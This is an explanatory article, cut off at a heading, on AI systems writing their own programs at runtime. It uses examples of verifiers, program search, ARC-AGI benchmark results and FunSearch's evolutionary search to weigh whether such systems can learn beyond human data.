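# Program synthesis at runtime, and whether systems that write their own programs can learn beyond human-supplied data

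## What it means for an AI system to write its own programs, and the argument that this frees it from human data

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from a statement of what the program should do. Computer scientists have worked on the problem since 1957, when the logician Alonzo Church asked how to derive a circuit from mathematical requirements. For most of that time, they aimed to save programmers work or rule out their mistakes. Large language models, which produce text and code by predicting a sequence piece by piece, can now also write programs for their own use. In runtime program synthesis, a model with access to a computer writes a small program in the middle of a task, runs it, reads the result and continues, without anyone needing to look at the code.

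Some researchers think that writing their own programs could change how AI systems learn. Current models get most of their knowledge from text and code that people wrote, and the supply of both is limited. A computer can generate any number of programs and run each one to see whether it works. If a model could learn from the programs that work, its progress might stop depending on human examples.

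### Specifications, verifiers and models

A program's specification states what the program must do. The strictest kind is a logical formula, which leaves nothing to interpret. For a function f that returns the larger of two numbers x and y, the formula requires that f(x, y) equal x or y, and that it be at least as large as both. A program that meets these conditions for every pair of numbers is correct.

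*From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025), a thesis that reviews the field, traces this approach to Cordell Green, who in 1969 treated synthesis as theorem proving. The theorem has the form ∀x ∃z R(x, z), meaning that for every input x there is an output z that stands in the required relation R to x. A constructive proof has to show how to find z, so a synthesiser can extract the program from the proof. But someone must first write R down completely and without error, which the thesis describes as often no easier than writing the code. Weaker specifications, such as a few input-output examples, a set of tests, a score to maximise or a request in plain English, take less effort to write but leave more of the program's behaviour unspecified.

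Here, a verifier is an automatic procedure that judges an output, so a person who reads and approves code does not count. One example is a test suite, which runs a program and compares its results with the expected ones. Others are a scoring function, which returns a number such as the program's running time, and a proof checker, which confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from the rules.

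The model starts as a base model, a language model initially trained on large amounts of mostly human-written text and code. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. One way developers train it further is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task several times, a verifier scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This method doesn't require worked answers, but it does require tasks, a verifier and at least an occasional success, because if every attempt at a task fails, the procedure has no successful attempt to reinforce.

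### One small task from start to finish

Suppose someone gives an AI system a spreadsheet column of ten thousand dates in mixed formats and wants them all as year-month-day. The person supplies three examples: "2024-03-07" stays as it is, "7 March 2024" becomes "2024-03-07", and "31/12/2023" becomes "2023-12-31". Those three pairs are the specification. A few lines of code that compare actual with expected output serve as the verifier. The model writes this:

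```python
from datetime import datetime

def clean(s):
    for pattern in ("%Y-%m-%d", "%d %B %Y", "%m/%d/%Y"):
        try:
            return datetime.strptime(s, pattern).strftime("%Y-%m-%d")
        except ValueError:
            pass
    raise ValueError("no pattern fits: " + s)
```

The program tries each pattern in turn and uses the first that fits. It gets two of the three examples right and stops on "31/12/2023" with the message "no pattern fits", because its last pattern puts the month first and there is no month 31. The scaffold, the ordinary code that manages the model's prompts and tools, copies the error message into the next prompt. The model swaps month and day in the last pattern. All three examples now pass, and the system runs the program on the whole column.

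The model would also have passed if it had kept the month-first pattern and added a day-first pattern to try when the first failed, since "31/12/2023" would then have been parsed correctly. But the two repaired programs disagree about "04/05/2024". One returns 4 May and the other 5 April, and nothing in the specification shows which date the person meant. Passing shows that a program handles the three example rows correctly, and it is evidence about the other rows only to the extent that the examples represent them.

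### Many attempts at once

Repair after an error message is one way to get to a working program. A blunter way is to ask for many programs and let the verifier pick. The usual measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

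pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this comes to about 63%, so a model that fails on 99% of its tries is more likely than not to solve the problem at least once in 100 tries. This is only useful if a verifier can pick out the correct program.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using it with an average success rate can mislead. If a model has a 2% chance per attempt on half the problems in a test and no chance on the rest, its average success rate is 1%, as before. With a hundred attempts per problem it solves about 43% of the set, but it can never solve more than half, however many attempts it makes, because p = 0 for the rest. So when training makes a model better at first attempts, it may have raised p where p was already above zero, or it may have raised p above zero on problems the model previously could not solve. Much of the dispute about self-training is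 over which of these has happened.

### Four things to do with a program

What the system does with a program after writing it matters at least as much as how it wrote it. There are four main uses, and many systems combine them:

- Run it once. The date cleaner converts the column and the system discards it.
- Search among many. The system writes hundreds of candidates, scores them on correctness or speed, and keeps the best, perhaps after using good ones as starting points for further candidates.
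- Store it. The system files the date cleaner in a library, a store of program pieces for later tasks, and calls it the next time a messy column turns up.
- Train on it. The passing program becomes training material, and the model's weights change so that it is more likely to write such programs unaided.

Only training changes the model's weights. Search can produce a better program than the model would write in one attempt, but it leaves the model's own abilities unchanged. A library of saved programs grows from task to task, and a system with a good one may look as though it has learned a great deal, but removing the library leaves only the original model. Claims that an AI system "learns from its own code" can refer to storage or to training, and evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

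### How much human text there is

Interest in self-written programs comes partly from a worry that language models will run out of human-written text to train on. In *Will we run out of data?*, a study from the forecasting institute Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how much public human-written text exists and when language models would have used all of it. They measured text in tokens, the fragments a model splits text into. One token is about 0.8 of an English word.

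Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of text on the searchable web from the size of Google's index, which they put at 250 billion pages. They assumed about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token. These central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens, and the paper's median is 510 trillion. Because much web text is too poor to help a model, they judged that only 10% to 40% of it, after the removal of duplicates, is usable without much loss. But a model can keep learning from the same text over several passes, which they treated as multiplying the stock by up to five.

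| Stock of text | Estimate (trillion tokens) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100 to 260 (95%) |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 (95%) |
| Whole web, including pages search engines do not list | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 (95%) |
| Effective stock after both corrections | 300 | 100 to 1,000 (90%) |

The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, they would grow thirty-fold in just under four years, which matches the paper's median date of 2028 for full use of the stock. The 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032. The date depends on how developers train. Many use more text on a smaller model than would be optimal for training alone, because small models are cheaper to run, and an extreme form of this practice would have used up the stock by 2025.

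In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They say they pushed the date back because newer work showed that carefully filtered web pages can beat hand-picked collections and that repetition does little harm. Their 2024 figure still appears to be the newest full estimate. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) provides a partial check, putting Common Crawl at over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens, in line with the table. It gives the typical size of a training set as 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. That is well below the stock, but the forecast concerned the largest models rather than typical ones.

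Estimates based on web archives also appear to underrepresent long documents. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) examined a collection of PDF files from the web and found that Common Crawl, which at the time cut off every file at one mebibyte, had truncated 23% of the documents. Those documents held 63% of the text. Common Crawl has since raised the limit to five mebibytes, but 30% of the collection's text would still be in truncated files. These figures cover PDFs and cannot simply be scaled up to the whole web.

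Public statements have been less careful than the estimates. TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* reports Elon Musk's claim that AI training had used up practically all human knowledge by 2024. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejects that framing, noting that developers built almost all of these models from the public web. Villalobos and colleagues deliberately excluded private material such as instant messages from their count, because legal obstacles and scattered ownership make its large-scale use unlikely. They also did not predict a sudden halt. Developers could keep enlarging models on a fixed stock of text, which by the group's rough model would be worth up to a further hundredfold increase in computing before the gains level off.

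The obvious substitute for human data is synthetic data, which is training material that a model generates. In the remarks that TRT World reports, Musk described a model that writes an essay and then grades it, and he said the difficulty is knowing whether an answer is real or hallucinated. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) calls the quality of synthetic data inherently unverifiable in open domains. Programs avoid at least part of this problem because a computer can run them. Consistent with this, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) found synthetic data reliable only in fairly narrow fields and named mathematics and coding, both of which have automatic checks.

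Generating data also requires computing power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* considers a future in which it takes large amounts, spread over several sites. A developer who replaces human text with self-generated programs is then limited by chips and electricity instead of the supply of text, although that limit is easier to raise.

### The case for learning from experience

A different argument would hold even if human text were endless. Its best-known version appears in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). David Silver led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems and has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, around the idea. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

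They argue first that a system that imitates people can become competent at many things people do, but that new theorems, technologies and scientific results are by definition missing from the human record. More human text would not supply them. Their second argument is that most of the sources able to improve a strong system are already used up or soon will be. In a lecture reported by Physics World, Silver left out the supply argument and said that giving a machine human knowledge avoids the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

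"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that training data must improve as the learner improves. Any fixed method of generating synthetic data will fall behind, because the learner masters what it produces and the method keeps producing the same thing. Interaction avoids this problem because a stronger agent tries harder things and gets different results. The paper's main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, which started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof system. It went on to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

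Silver and Sutton also want the system to learn from what they call grounded rewards, which measure what actually happened, such as an exam result, a heart rate or the strength of a new material. When a human expert rates an answer in advance, the system gets no credit for a strategy the expert fails to appreciate, so the expert's judgement limits what it can learn. They illustrate the danger of doing without grounded rewards with a system trained on human reasoning from different periods. Five thousand years ago it would have explained a physical problem by spirits, and three hundred years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each of those stages by experiment, and on this view a machine would have to do the same.

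Running code is a modest source of experience. Silver and Sutton mention it as a place where the shift toward learning from experience has already begun, since coding systems increasingly learn by running programs and observing the results. Running code is fast, repeatable and takes few resources, which is true of few other kinds of experience. But it is also narrow, because running a program shows what the program does and provides no information about heart rates or steel.

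The essay proposes a direction more than it reports results, and its strongest evidence comes from areas where checking is close to perfect, such as formal proofs checked by software. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered Go, poker and video games but did not move from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. They predict that the next generation of systems, starting from language models, will do so.

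### The argument in five premises

Applied to programs, the case for freedom from human data needs five things to be true.

1. A system can write programs that no human wrote. In a trivial sense this is certain, since nobody had written that exact date cleaner before. The claim becomes interesting when the program contains a method that people did not know.
2. Running the programs gives a trustworthy verdict without humans. The two date cleaners that both passed and then disagreed about 4 May show how it can fail.
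3. Training on what passes adds ability. If training only makes a model quicker to produce what it would have found in a hundred attempts, that is useful, but the set of problems it can solve has not grown.
4. Suitable new tasks do not run out. A computer can make a million variations on the date problem in an afternoon, and a model will stop learning from them after the first few hundred. A suitable task lies just beyond what the model can reliably do, and someone or something has to keep finding such tasks.
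5. What the model learns from programs carries over to other subjects. Without this the result is a very good programmer, which is worth having, but not what Silver and Sutton mean when they write of superhuman intelligence across many fields.

The premises are largely independent, and their failures have different effects. If a verdict is wrong, the model trains on a mistake, which corrupts everything that builds on it. A shortage of tasks only stops progress. If what the model learns does not carry over to other areas, the gain is real but limited to one area.

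### Three meanings of "beyond human-supplied data"

People use "free from human data" in different senses, so those who disagree about it are sometimes making compatible claims. It can mean that one stage of training used no human examples. That is true of the stage in which AlphaProof generated a hundred million proofs. It is also true of work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, also cited by Silver and Sutton, in which a model developed problem-solving strategies from rewards alone. Before those stages, however, AlphaProof had trained on an initial hundred thousand human proofs, and DeepSeek's model had trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

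It can also mean that the system uses no human examples at all. It starts from random weights and learns only from data generated by computation, such as AlphaZero's training games. People still design the programming language and write the verifier, and the date cleaner above relies on a library in which programmers had already recorded that March is the third month. Silver and Sutton concede in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience, and much of that experience is of humans.

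Learning beyond human data can also mean gaining an ability greater than the human examples contain. This is the claim most people care about, and it cannot be settled by looking at what a system was trained on. A system trained without any human examples may still perform poorly, while one trained on the whole web may prove something new. To establish the claim, a researcher would have to show that the system solves problems that the base model fails even with a very large number of attempts, or problems that people have tried and failed to solve.

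The three meanings depend on different premises. Leaving human examples out of one stage requires self-written programs, a reliable verdict on them, and little else. Leaving them out of every stage depends far more on the supply of tasks, since there are no human problems to draw on, and on skills carrying over from programs to other subjects, since the model has been trained only on programs. Greater ability requires, above all, that training add something new. A model that trains on its own date-cleaning programs meets the first meaning immediately, but it could continue for years without getting any closer to the other two.

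## Searching for a program that solves the task in hand

The simplest way to find a program that meets a specification is to try every program, shortest first, until one passes the verifier. But a search that waits for each program to end will hang on the first one that never finishes, and no general test can identify all such programs in advance.

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a way round the problem. Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives each a fixed share of the computing time, so a program stuck in a loop wastes only its own share. A program p that is |p| bits long gets 2^(−|p|) of the time, which means that each extra bit halves the share. If p solves the task and takes t steps to run and check, it will have had its t steps once the whole search has used about

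2^|p| × t steps

With t = 1,000, finding a 20-bit program takes about 10^9 steps, or one second on a machine that carries out a billion steps a second. On the same machine, finding a 40-bit program takes about 10^15 steps, or nearly two weeks, and finding a 60-bit program takes some 36,000 years. Forty bits hold five characters of ordinary text, and the date cleaner in the previous section has more than two hundred.

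For a given kind of problem, the factor 2^|p| stays the same however large the input gets, so in theory Levin search is slower than the best possible program only by a constant factor. In practice, that factor makes the search far too slow to use. Levin search still shows that a search needs only a verifier and a preference for short programs (the same preference that defines the Solomonoff prior), with no human examples. Practical methods are faster because they use outside knowledge, most of which has come from people.

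### Letting a network choose where to look

A designer can build such knowledge into the programming language. Suppose a small language for grid puzzles has 64 operations, such as "rotate the grid" or "keep the largest shape". Naming one operation takes 6 bits, so a chain of five takes 30 bits, and a fast computer can try all of the billion or so possible chains. The same program might need thousands of bits in a general-purpose language. The designer has made the search feasible by guessing which operations the puzzles will need, and the search can't solve a puzzle that needs other operations.

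A neural network can narrow the search further. Developers train it on tasks whose programs they already know, and it learns to use a new task's examples to assign each operation a probability. The search then tries the most probable programs first. If the network gives the right program a probability of q, at most 1/q programs can be at least as probable, so the search reaches the right one within 1/q tries. Levin search is the case where q depends only on the program's length.

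In the 64-operation language, a network that assigns each of the five correct operations a probability of one quarter gives the correct chain a probability of 1 in 4^5, or about one in a thousand. That cuts the search a millionfold. But if the network assigns one of those operations a probability of only one in a thousand, the search needs up to 256,000 tries, and if it assigns that operation zero probability, the search never succeeds. A developer can guard against this by reserving a small part of the computing time for blind enumeration, although this helps little with long programs.

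Language models made the hand-built language unnecessary. A model trained on human code can read the examples and write a whole program in Python, and it can do this hundreds of times with different results. The system samples programs instead of listing them in order, then keeps those that pass or has the model repair one that fails, as with the date cleaner. In the formula, the failed attempt and its error message are new evidence, which changes the probabilities from which the model draws its next program. This helps a great deal if the failed attempt was close, but if it rested on the wrong idea, the model may keep patching that idea when a fresh start would be better.

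Sampling from a language model may also produce the same mistaken program a hundred times, whereas Levin search enumerates programs without trying any twice and eventually reaches every one.

### A small grid puzzle

Researchers have tested these methods most publicly on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. In the first two versions, each task shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a hidden change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two tasks share a rule, so memorised solutions don't help. People find most tasks easy, with a median attempt time of 2.3 minutes, according to Case and Danger in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026).

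Here is a much easier puzzle of the same type, with 0 for an empty cell and other digits for colours:

```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test

input     2 0 0         0 4 0         5 0 0
          0 0 0         0 0 0         0 0 6
          0 0 3         0 0 0         7 0 0

output    0 0 0         0 0 0           ?
          0 0 0         0 0 0
          2 0 3         0 4 0
```

A language model might propose these three programs:

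```python
def flip(grid):
    return grid[::-1]

def bottom_row(grid):
    last = [max(column) for column in zip(*grid)]
    return [[0] * len(last) for _ in grid[:-1]] + [last]

def settle(grid):
    columns = []
    for column in zip(*grid):
        colours = [c for c in column if c != 0]
        columns.append([0] * (len(column) - len(colours)) + colours)
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*columns)]
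```

`flip` turns the grid upside down. It gets Example 2 right, but in Example 1 it moves the 3 to the top, so it fails the check. `bottom_row` empties the grid and writes each column's highest number at the bottom. `settle` makes the coloured cells fall and stack up. Both reproduce the two examples exactly.

The two programs give different outputs on the test grid, whose left column contains two coloured cells. `settle` leaves the 5 resting on the 7, while `bottom_row` deletes the 5. If the puzzle's author meant that things fall, `bottom_row` is wrong despite passing every available check. It is also the shorter program, so a search that favours short programs would select it.

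One more example with two colours in a column would settle the matter, but the solver can't make one, because it would need to know the rule to work out the correct output. Johan Land, an independent researcher, faced this problem while building a solver for ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from 2025. He considered creating extra examples by recolouring and rotating the given ones, as he explains in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026). But a program that overfits the originals will usually pass recoloured copies too, and rotation breaks any rule in which "down" matters, such as this one.

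The real puzzles contain the same trap. In one that Land describes, the examples show water flowing downwards, and the test grid adds walls that block it. Most of his solver's 29 candidate answers ignored the walls, and the solver chose a wrong answer even though a few candidates handled them correctly. ARC-AGI allows two answers per test grid partly because some puzzles are ambiguous, and a solver can use the second to hedge. On a puzzle about stamping a pattern, Land's solver submitted one answer for each way of treating the edge of the grid, and one was right.

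### Scores on the grid puzzles

In the first public ARC contest, held on the competition site Kaggle in 2020, the best entries enumerated chains of hand-written grid operations. Scores then rose slowly for several years. Ryan Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) showed how much sampling many programs could raise scores. His system had a language model write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, used the puzzle's examples to choose among them, and had the model revise the most promising. It solved 50% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In December 2024 Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% on a non-public set by having a model improve Python programs over several generations. He then replaced the Python with plain English instructions, which a model both wrote and followed, and in September 2025 scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The English instructions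 could express rules that are awkward to code, but the computer could no longer execute them exactly.

Land's solver, which led the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in February 2026 with 72.9%, is only partly a program search. It asks three language models for up to 29 independent answers to each puzzle. Eight come from reasoning over the grids as text, ten from looking at them as pictures, and eleven from writing code. In the official run, OpenAI's privacy settings disabled the tool that lets its models run code as they work, so the solver had to use programs written in a single attempt, with no chance to see and fix errors. Three copies of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, decide the final answer, rather than a check against the examples. Each copy reads the reasoning behind all the candidates and chooses two answers.

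Land published detailed results for his own run on the public puzzles, where the models could repair their code. He collected all 29 candidates on 130 test grids. Only code produced a correct answer for seven of those grids, only pictures for six and only text for two. His overlap counts imply that the code candidates solved 95 of the 130 at least once, and the text and picture candidates together solved 101. Code was therefore a strong contributor, but most puzzles didn't depend on it, and it accounted for about half the cost of generating candidates, more than any other method. These counts measure whether a correct answer was available, not what the solver would have scored without code. Land didn't test that because each full run cost about $2,400.

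Case and Danger left out neural networks. Their system, AlexNot, looks for programs that compress a puzzle's examples, meaning short programs that leave few errors to correct. It uses evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers for basic notions that nearly all people share, such as movement and counting. AlexNot solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Land's solver reached 76.1% on the same set at about 560,000 times the cost per puzzle.

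AlexNot shows that program search can solve some new puzzles without any training on human text, but people still supplied the pattern-matchers. Its score also isn't evidence that writing programs is the key to solving these puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that fills in the output grid cell by cell and writes no program. Trained only on ARC material, it scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, or 22% when eight copies worked together. The two methods may be good at different puzzles. Li and colleagues (2025), whose study Land summarises, found that inferring a program and predicting the grid directly succeed on different kinds of ARC problem, and that combining them came close to human performance on the original benchmark. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system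 that won the 2025 contest, and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

| System on ARC-AGI-2 | Use of programs | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot (Case and Danger), public set | Every candidate is a program | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| GPT-5.2 at its "X-High" effort setting | No program search added | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | No program search added | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's solver | 11 of 29 candidates are programs | 72.9% | $38.99 |
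| Human panel | None | 100% | $17.00 |

All the AI scores except AlexNot's come from puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, doesn't publish. The human figure means that at least two of about 400 people solved each puzzle. Land scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 at about twenty times the cost per puzzle. He expected new models to close the gap, and they soon did. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, according to OpenAI's own table.

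Smaller systems have also caught up. In the ARC Prize contest results of 4 December 2026, four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, working with Simon Frieder's Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, won with 91.25%, using open-source AI and no internet connection. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), describes a system that infers rules from a few examples but doesn't explain how it does so, so the result can't be used as evidence for or against program search.

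### Programs that model a game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces grid pairs with small video games that have no instructions. The player must work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and scoring is based on how the number of actions used on each level compares with a human's first attempt. Semafor reported at the launch that, according to Chollet, even the top models scored below 1% and any rapid rise would be real progress.

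Program search fits these games well because an agent can write a program that imitates the game, test plans inside it and save its real actions for the plans that work. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent of this kind from OpenAI's coding software. The agent writes Python code that predicts how the game changes after each action, draws the resulting screen and searches for a sequence of moves that completes the level. A verifier replays every past action in the program and compares the predicted screens with the recorded ones, cell by cell. When the agent runs a plan through a supplied helper program, the helper stops at the first wrong prediction, which gives the agent a new observation that its program must reproduce.

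In a game, the specification grows during the search. As in the falling-cells puzzle, a program may reproduce everything seen so far and still be wrong about the next level, but the agent can test the program by taking actions in the game. The agent scored 58.12% on the 25 public games and finished 15 of them with GPT-5.5, compared with 41.29% and eight games finished with the older GPT-5.4.

Those scores don't show whether the programs were responsible for them, so *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a simplified agent. The first only had to keep notes about the game in ordinary text. The second also had to maintain a program that modeled the game. The third was also regularly prompted to simplify its program, and the fourth added the replay check and ready-made templates and tools. Each version played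 every game once per setting.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text notes | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replay-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.34 | – | – | 98.97 |
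| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 95.97 | – | – | 98.77 |

The GPT-5.6 Sol rows use an updated version of the scaffold, so they are comparable with each other but not strictly with the rows above. Requiring a program without a replay check lowered the score in three of the four settings where Rodionov tried it. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, text notes alone scored 58.85, about the same as his full original agent. The replay-checked version scored highest in every row, beating text notes by 2 to 13 points, but used roughly two to three times as many tokens. Switching to a stronger model usually affected the score more than switching versions.

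A replay check didn't prevent every failure. In one game with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the replay-checked agent scored 4.76 while the text-notes agent scored 90.56. The replay-checked agent had done well on the same game in other settings, and Rodionov attributes the collapse to tunnel vision in that run. With one run per game, chance could account for some of the smaller gaps in the table. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after the games had become public, so the games may have been in their training data. The text-notes agent could still use Python and wrote short scripts, but it didn't have to maintain a lasting program. The experiment therefore shows only that a strong model doesn't need to be required to maintain a program of the game. It didn't test whether the model could do without programs altogether.

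As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra holds the record on ARC Prize's unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Neither supplies a game simulator or a replay check.

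Memory can therefore matter more than any of Rodionov's additions. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6. In one game where no model on the leaderboard got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

Astra's score on the Standard harness is fairer for ranking models, because that harness treats all companies' models alike. Its score with the Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can do when its memory works as OpenAI intended. Critics in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that the higher score relies on a proprietary layer that rivals can't use. The article also reports ARC Prize's own warning that closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world. Both scores are already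 dated, since Zvi's weekly AI newsletter, *AI #195*, notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

### Does the search still have to be explicit?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition includes efficiency because, with unlimited time, even Levin search could solve any task whose solutions can be checked. He argues that neural networks learn by fitting smooth patterns to many examples, which works well when new cases resemble old ones. A puzzle with a new rule and only three examples gives them too little to fit. A program can state such a rule exactly by combining familiar pieces in a new order, and the computer can then test it. Because blind search would take too long, Chollet wants networks to suggest where to look while an explicit search assembles and tests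 the programs. In 2025 he co-founded a laboratory, Ndea, to pursue this combination.

Later results weaken the case for the strong form of his view. General models without program search have overtaken the specialised solvers on ARC-AGI-2, and Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 with little more than a good memory. Those who think general models have absorbed the search can also cite Rodionov's text-notes agent. Using GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, it finished every public game with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

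Chollet has a reply, and he gave an early version of it in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 became the first general model to do well on ARC-AGI-1. He suggested that o3 was searching over programs written as chains of reasoning in natural language. Astra's behaviour fits that description, since ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan moves. If that counts as program search, Chollet was right that solving new problems requires it, and at most wrong that engineers would have to build it by hand. But the reply makes his position harder to test, because almost any careful reasoning could be described as a search over programs in natural language. A sharper test would run the same model on sealed games with and without the ability to execute code. Rodionov's study comes closest to this,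 but all of its agents could execute code.

Where the search happens matters a good deal for learning without human data. Running a Python program against examples gives a result that doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but when a model reasons in its own shorthand, each step can be checked only by the model itself or, as in Land's solver, by another copy of a model. This makes little difference on a benchmark, because ARC Prize has the answers. A system that trains on its own solutions has no answer key, so it may still need explicit, executable programs even after it can score well without them.

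## Improving programs step by step against a score

Many problems in mathematics and engineering have a scoring function, so a search can start with a bad program and improve it step by step. The check on a grid puzzle returns only yes or no, which gives a nearly correct program the same result as a hopeless one.

Evolutionary program search improves programs against a score by keeping a population of them and making new ones out of the best. Older versions, known as genetic programming, changed programs randomly, using rules that a person had to write for each kind of problem. In newer versions, a language model makes the changes, so the search can use what the model has learned from human code.

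### One round of the search

The algorithm repeats six steps, often thousands or millions of times:

1. Choose parents. The system draws one or more programs from its database, favouring high scores.
2. Build a prompt that contains the parents and usually their scores.
3. Ask a language model for an improved version, either as a complete program or as an edit to part of one.
4. Run the new program under a time limit.
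5. Score the result, and discard the program if it crashed or broke the rules.
6. Store the program with its score, in a way that keeps the database varied.

Suppose a warehouse packs parcels into boxes that hold 30 kg each. Each parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms from 5 to 20, and the packer must place it before seeing the next. A fixed piece of code called the skeleton uses a function named `priority` to give a number to every box with enough room, including an empty one, and picks the box with the highest number. The search may change only that function. The score is the number of boxes needed for 1,000 test parcels that weigh 12,500 kg in total, and lower is better. The scores in this example are invented.

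The system draws two parents and puts them in the prompt with the weaker one first:

```python
def priority_v0(parcel, space):      # 455 boxes
    return 0                         # first box with room

def priority_v1(parcel, space):      # 446 boxes
    return -(space - parcel)         # tightest fit
```

It then asks for `priority_v2`. The model notices that a tight fit can leave a gap of 1 to 4 kg, which no parcel will ever fill, and writes this:

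```python
def priority_v2(parcel, space):
    gap = space - parcel
    if 0 < gap < 5:                  # useless gap
        return -100
    return -gap
```

The new function packs the parcels into 438 boxes, so it enters the database and will probably become a parent itself. Nobody told the model about useless gaps, but the person who wrote the skeleton had already decided that the program would pack one parcel at a time by ranking the boxes.

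Suppose the database also holds a function that prefers the emptiest box and needs 470 boxes. A search that kept only its best program would delete this function, and every later edit would refine the tight-fit idea. To prevent this, many systems divide the population into "islands" that evolve separately. They periodically clear the worst islands and restart each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island. Another method, MAP-elites, sorts programs into categories, such as short and long, and keeps the best program in each.

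### FunSearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was the first system of this kind to produce a new result on an established open problem, according to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023). The problem is to find the largest cap set, which is a set of points in a grid with no three on a line. Each point has n coordinates, all 0, 1 or 2, and lines that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the other. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to n = 6. For n = 8, the grid has 6,561 points, and the best known cap set before FunSearch had 496.

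FunSearch used a skeleton much like the warehouse one. The skeleton adds points one by one in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line, so every set it builds is a valid cap set. The initial priority function returned zero for every point. The language model was Codey, whose weights stayed fixed, and each prompt contained two earlier programs from one island. After roughly a million samples, FunSearch found a function that builds a cap set of 512 points.

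Romera-Paredes and colleagues reached 512 in only four of 140 runs, so luck played a large part. FunSearch was more reliable at packing items into bins, the problem behind the warehouse example. In all ten runs it found a rule that beat the two standard ones. On one test set, its rules used on average 0.44% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.90% for tightest fit. The test lists were twice as long as those used in the search, so the rules also worked beyond the examples used to find them.

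Because the output is a short program, people can read it and learn from it. In a related problem, FunSearch's first discovery raised a long-studied lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers saw that the program treated the coordinates in a highly symmetric way, so they restricted the next search to symmetric solutions and raised the bound to about 2.220. Most of the total gain came after a person had understood the program and narrowed the search.

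### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

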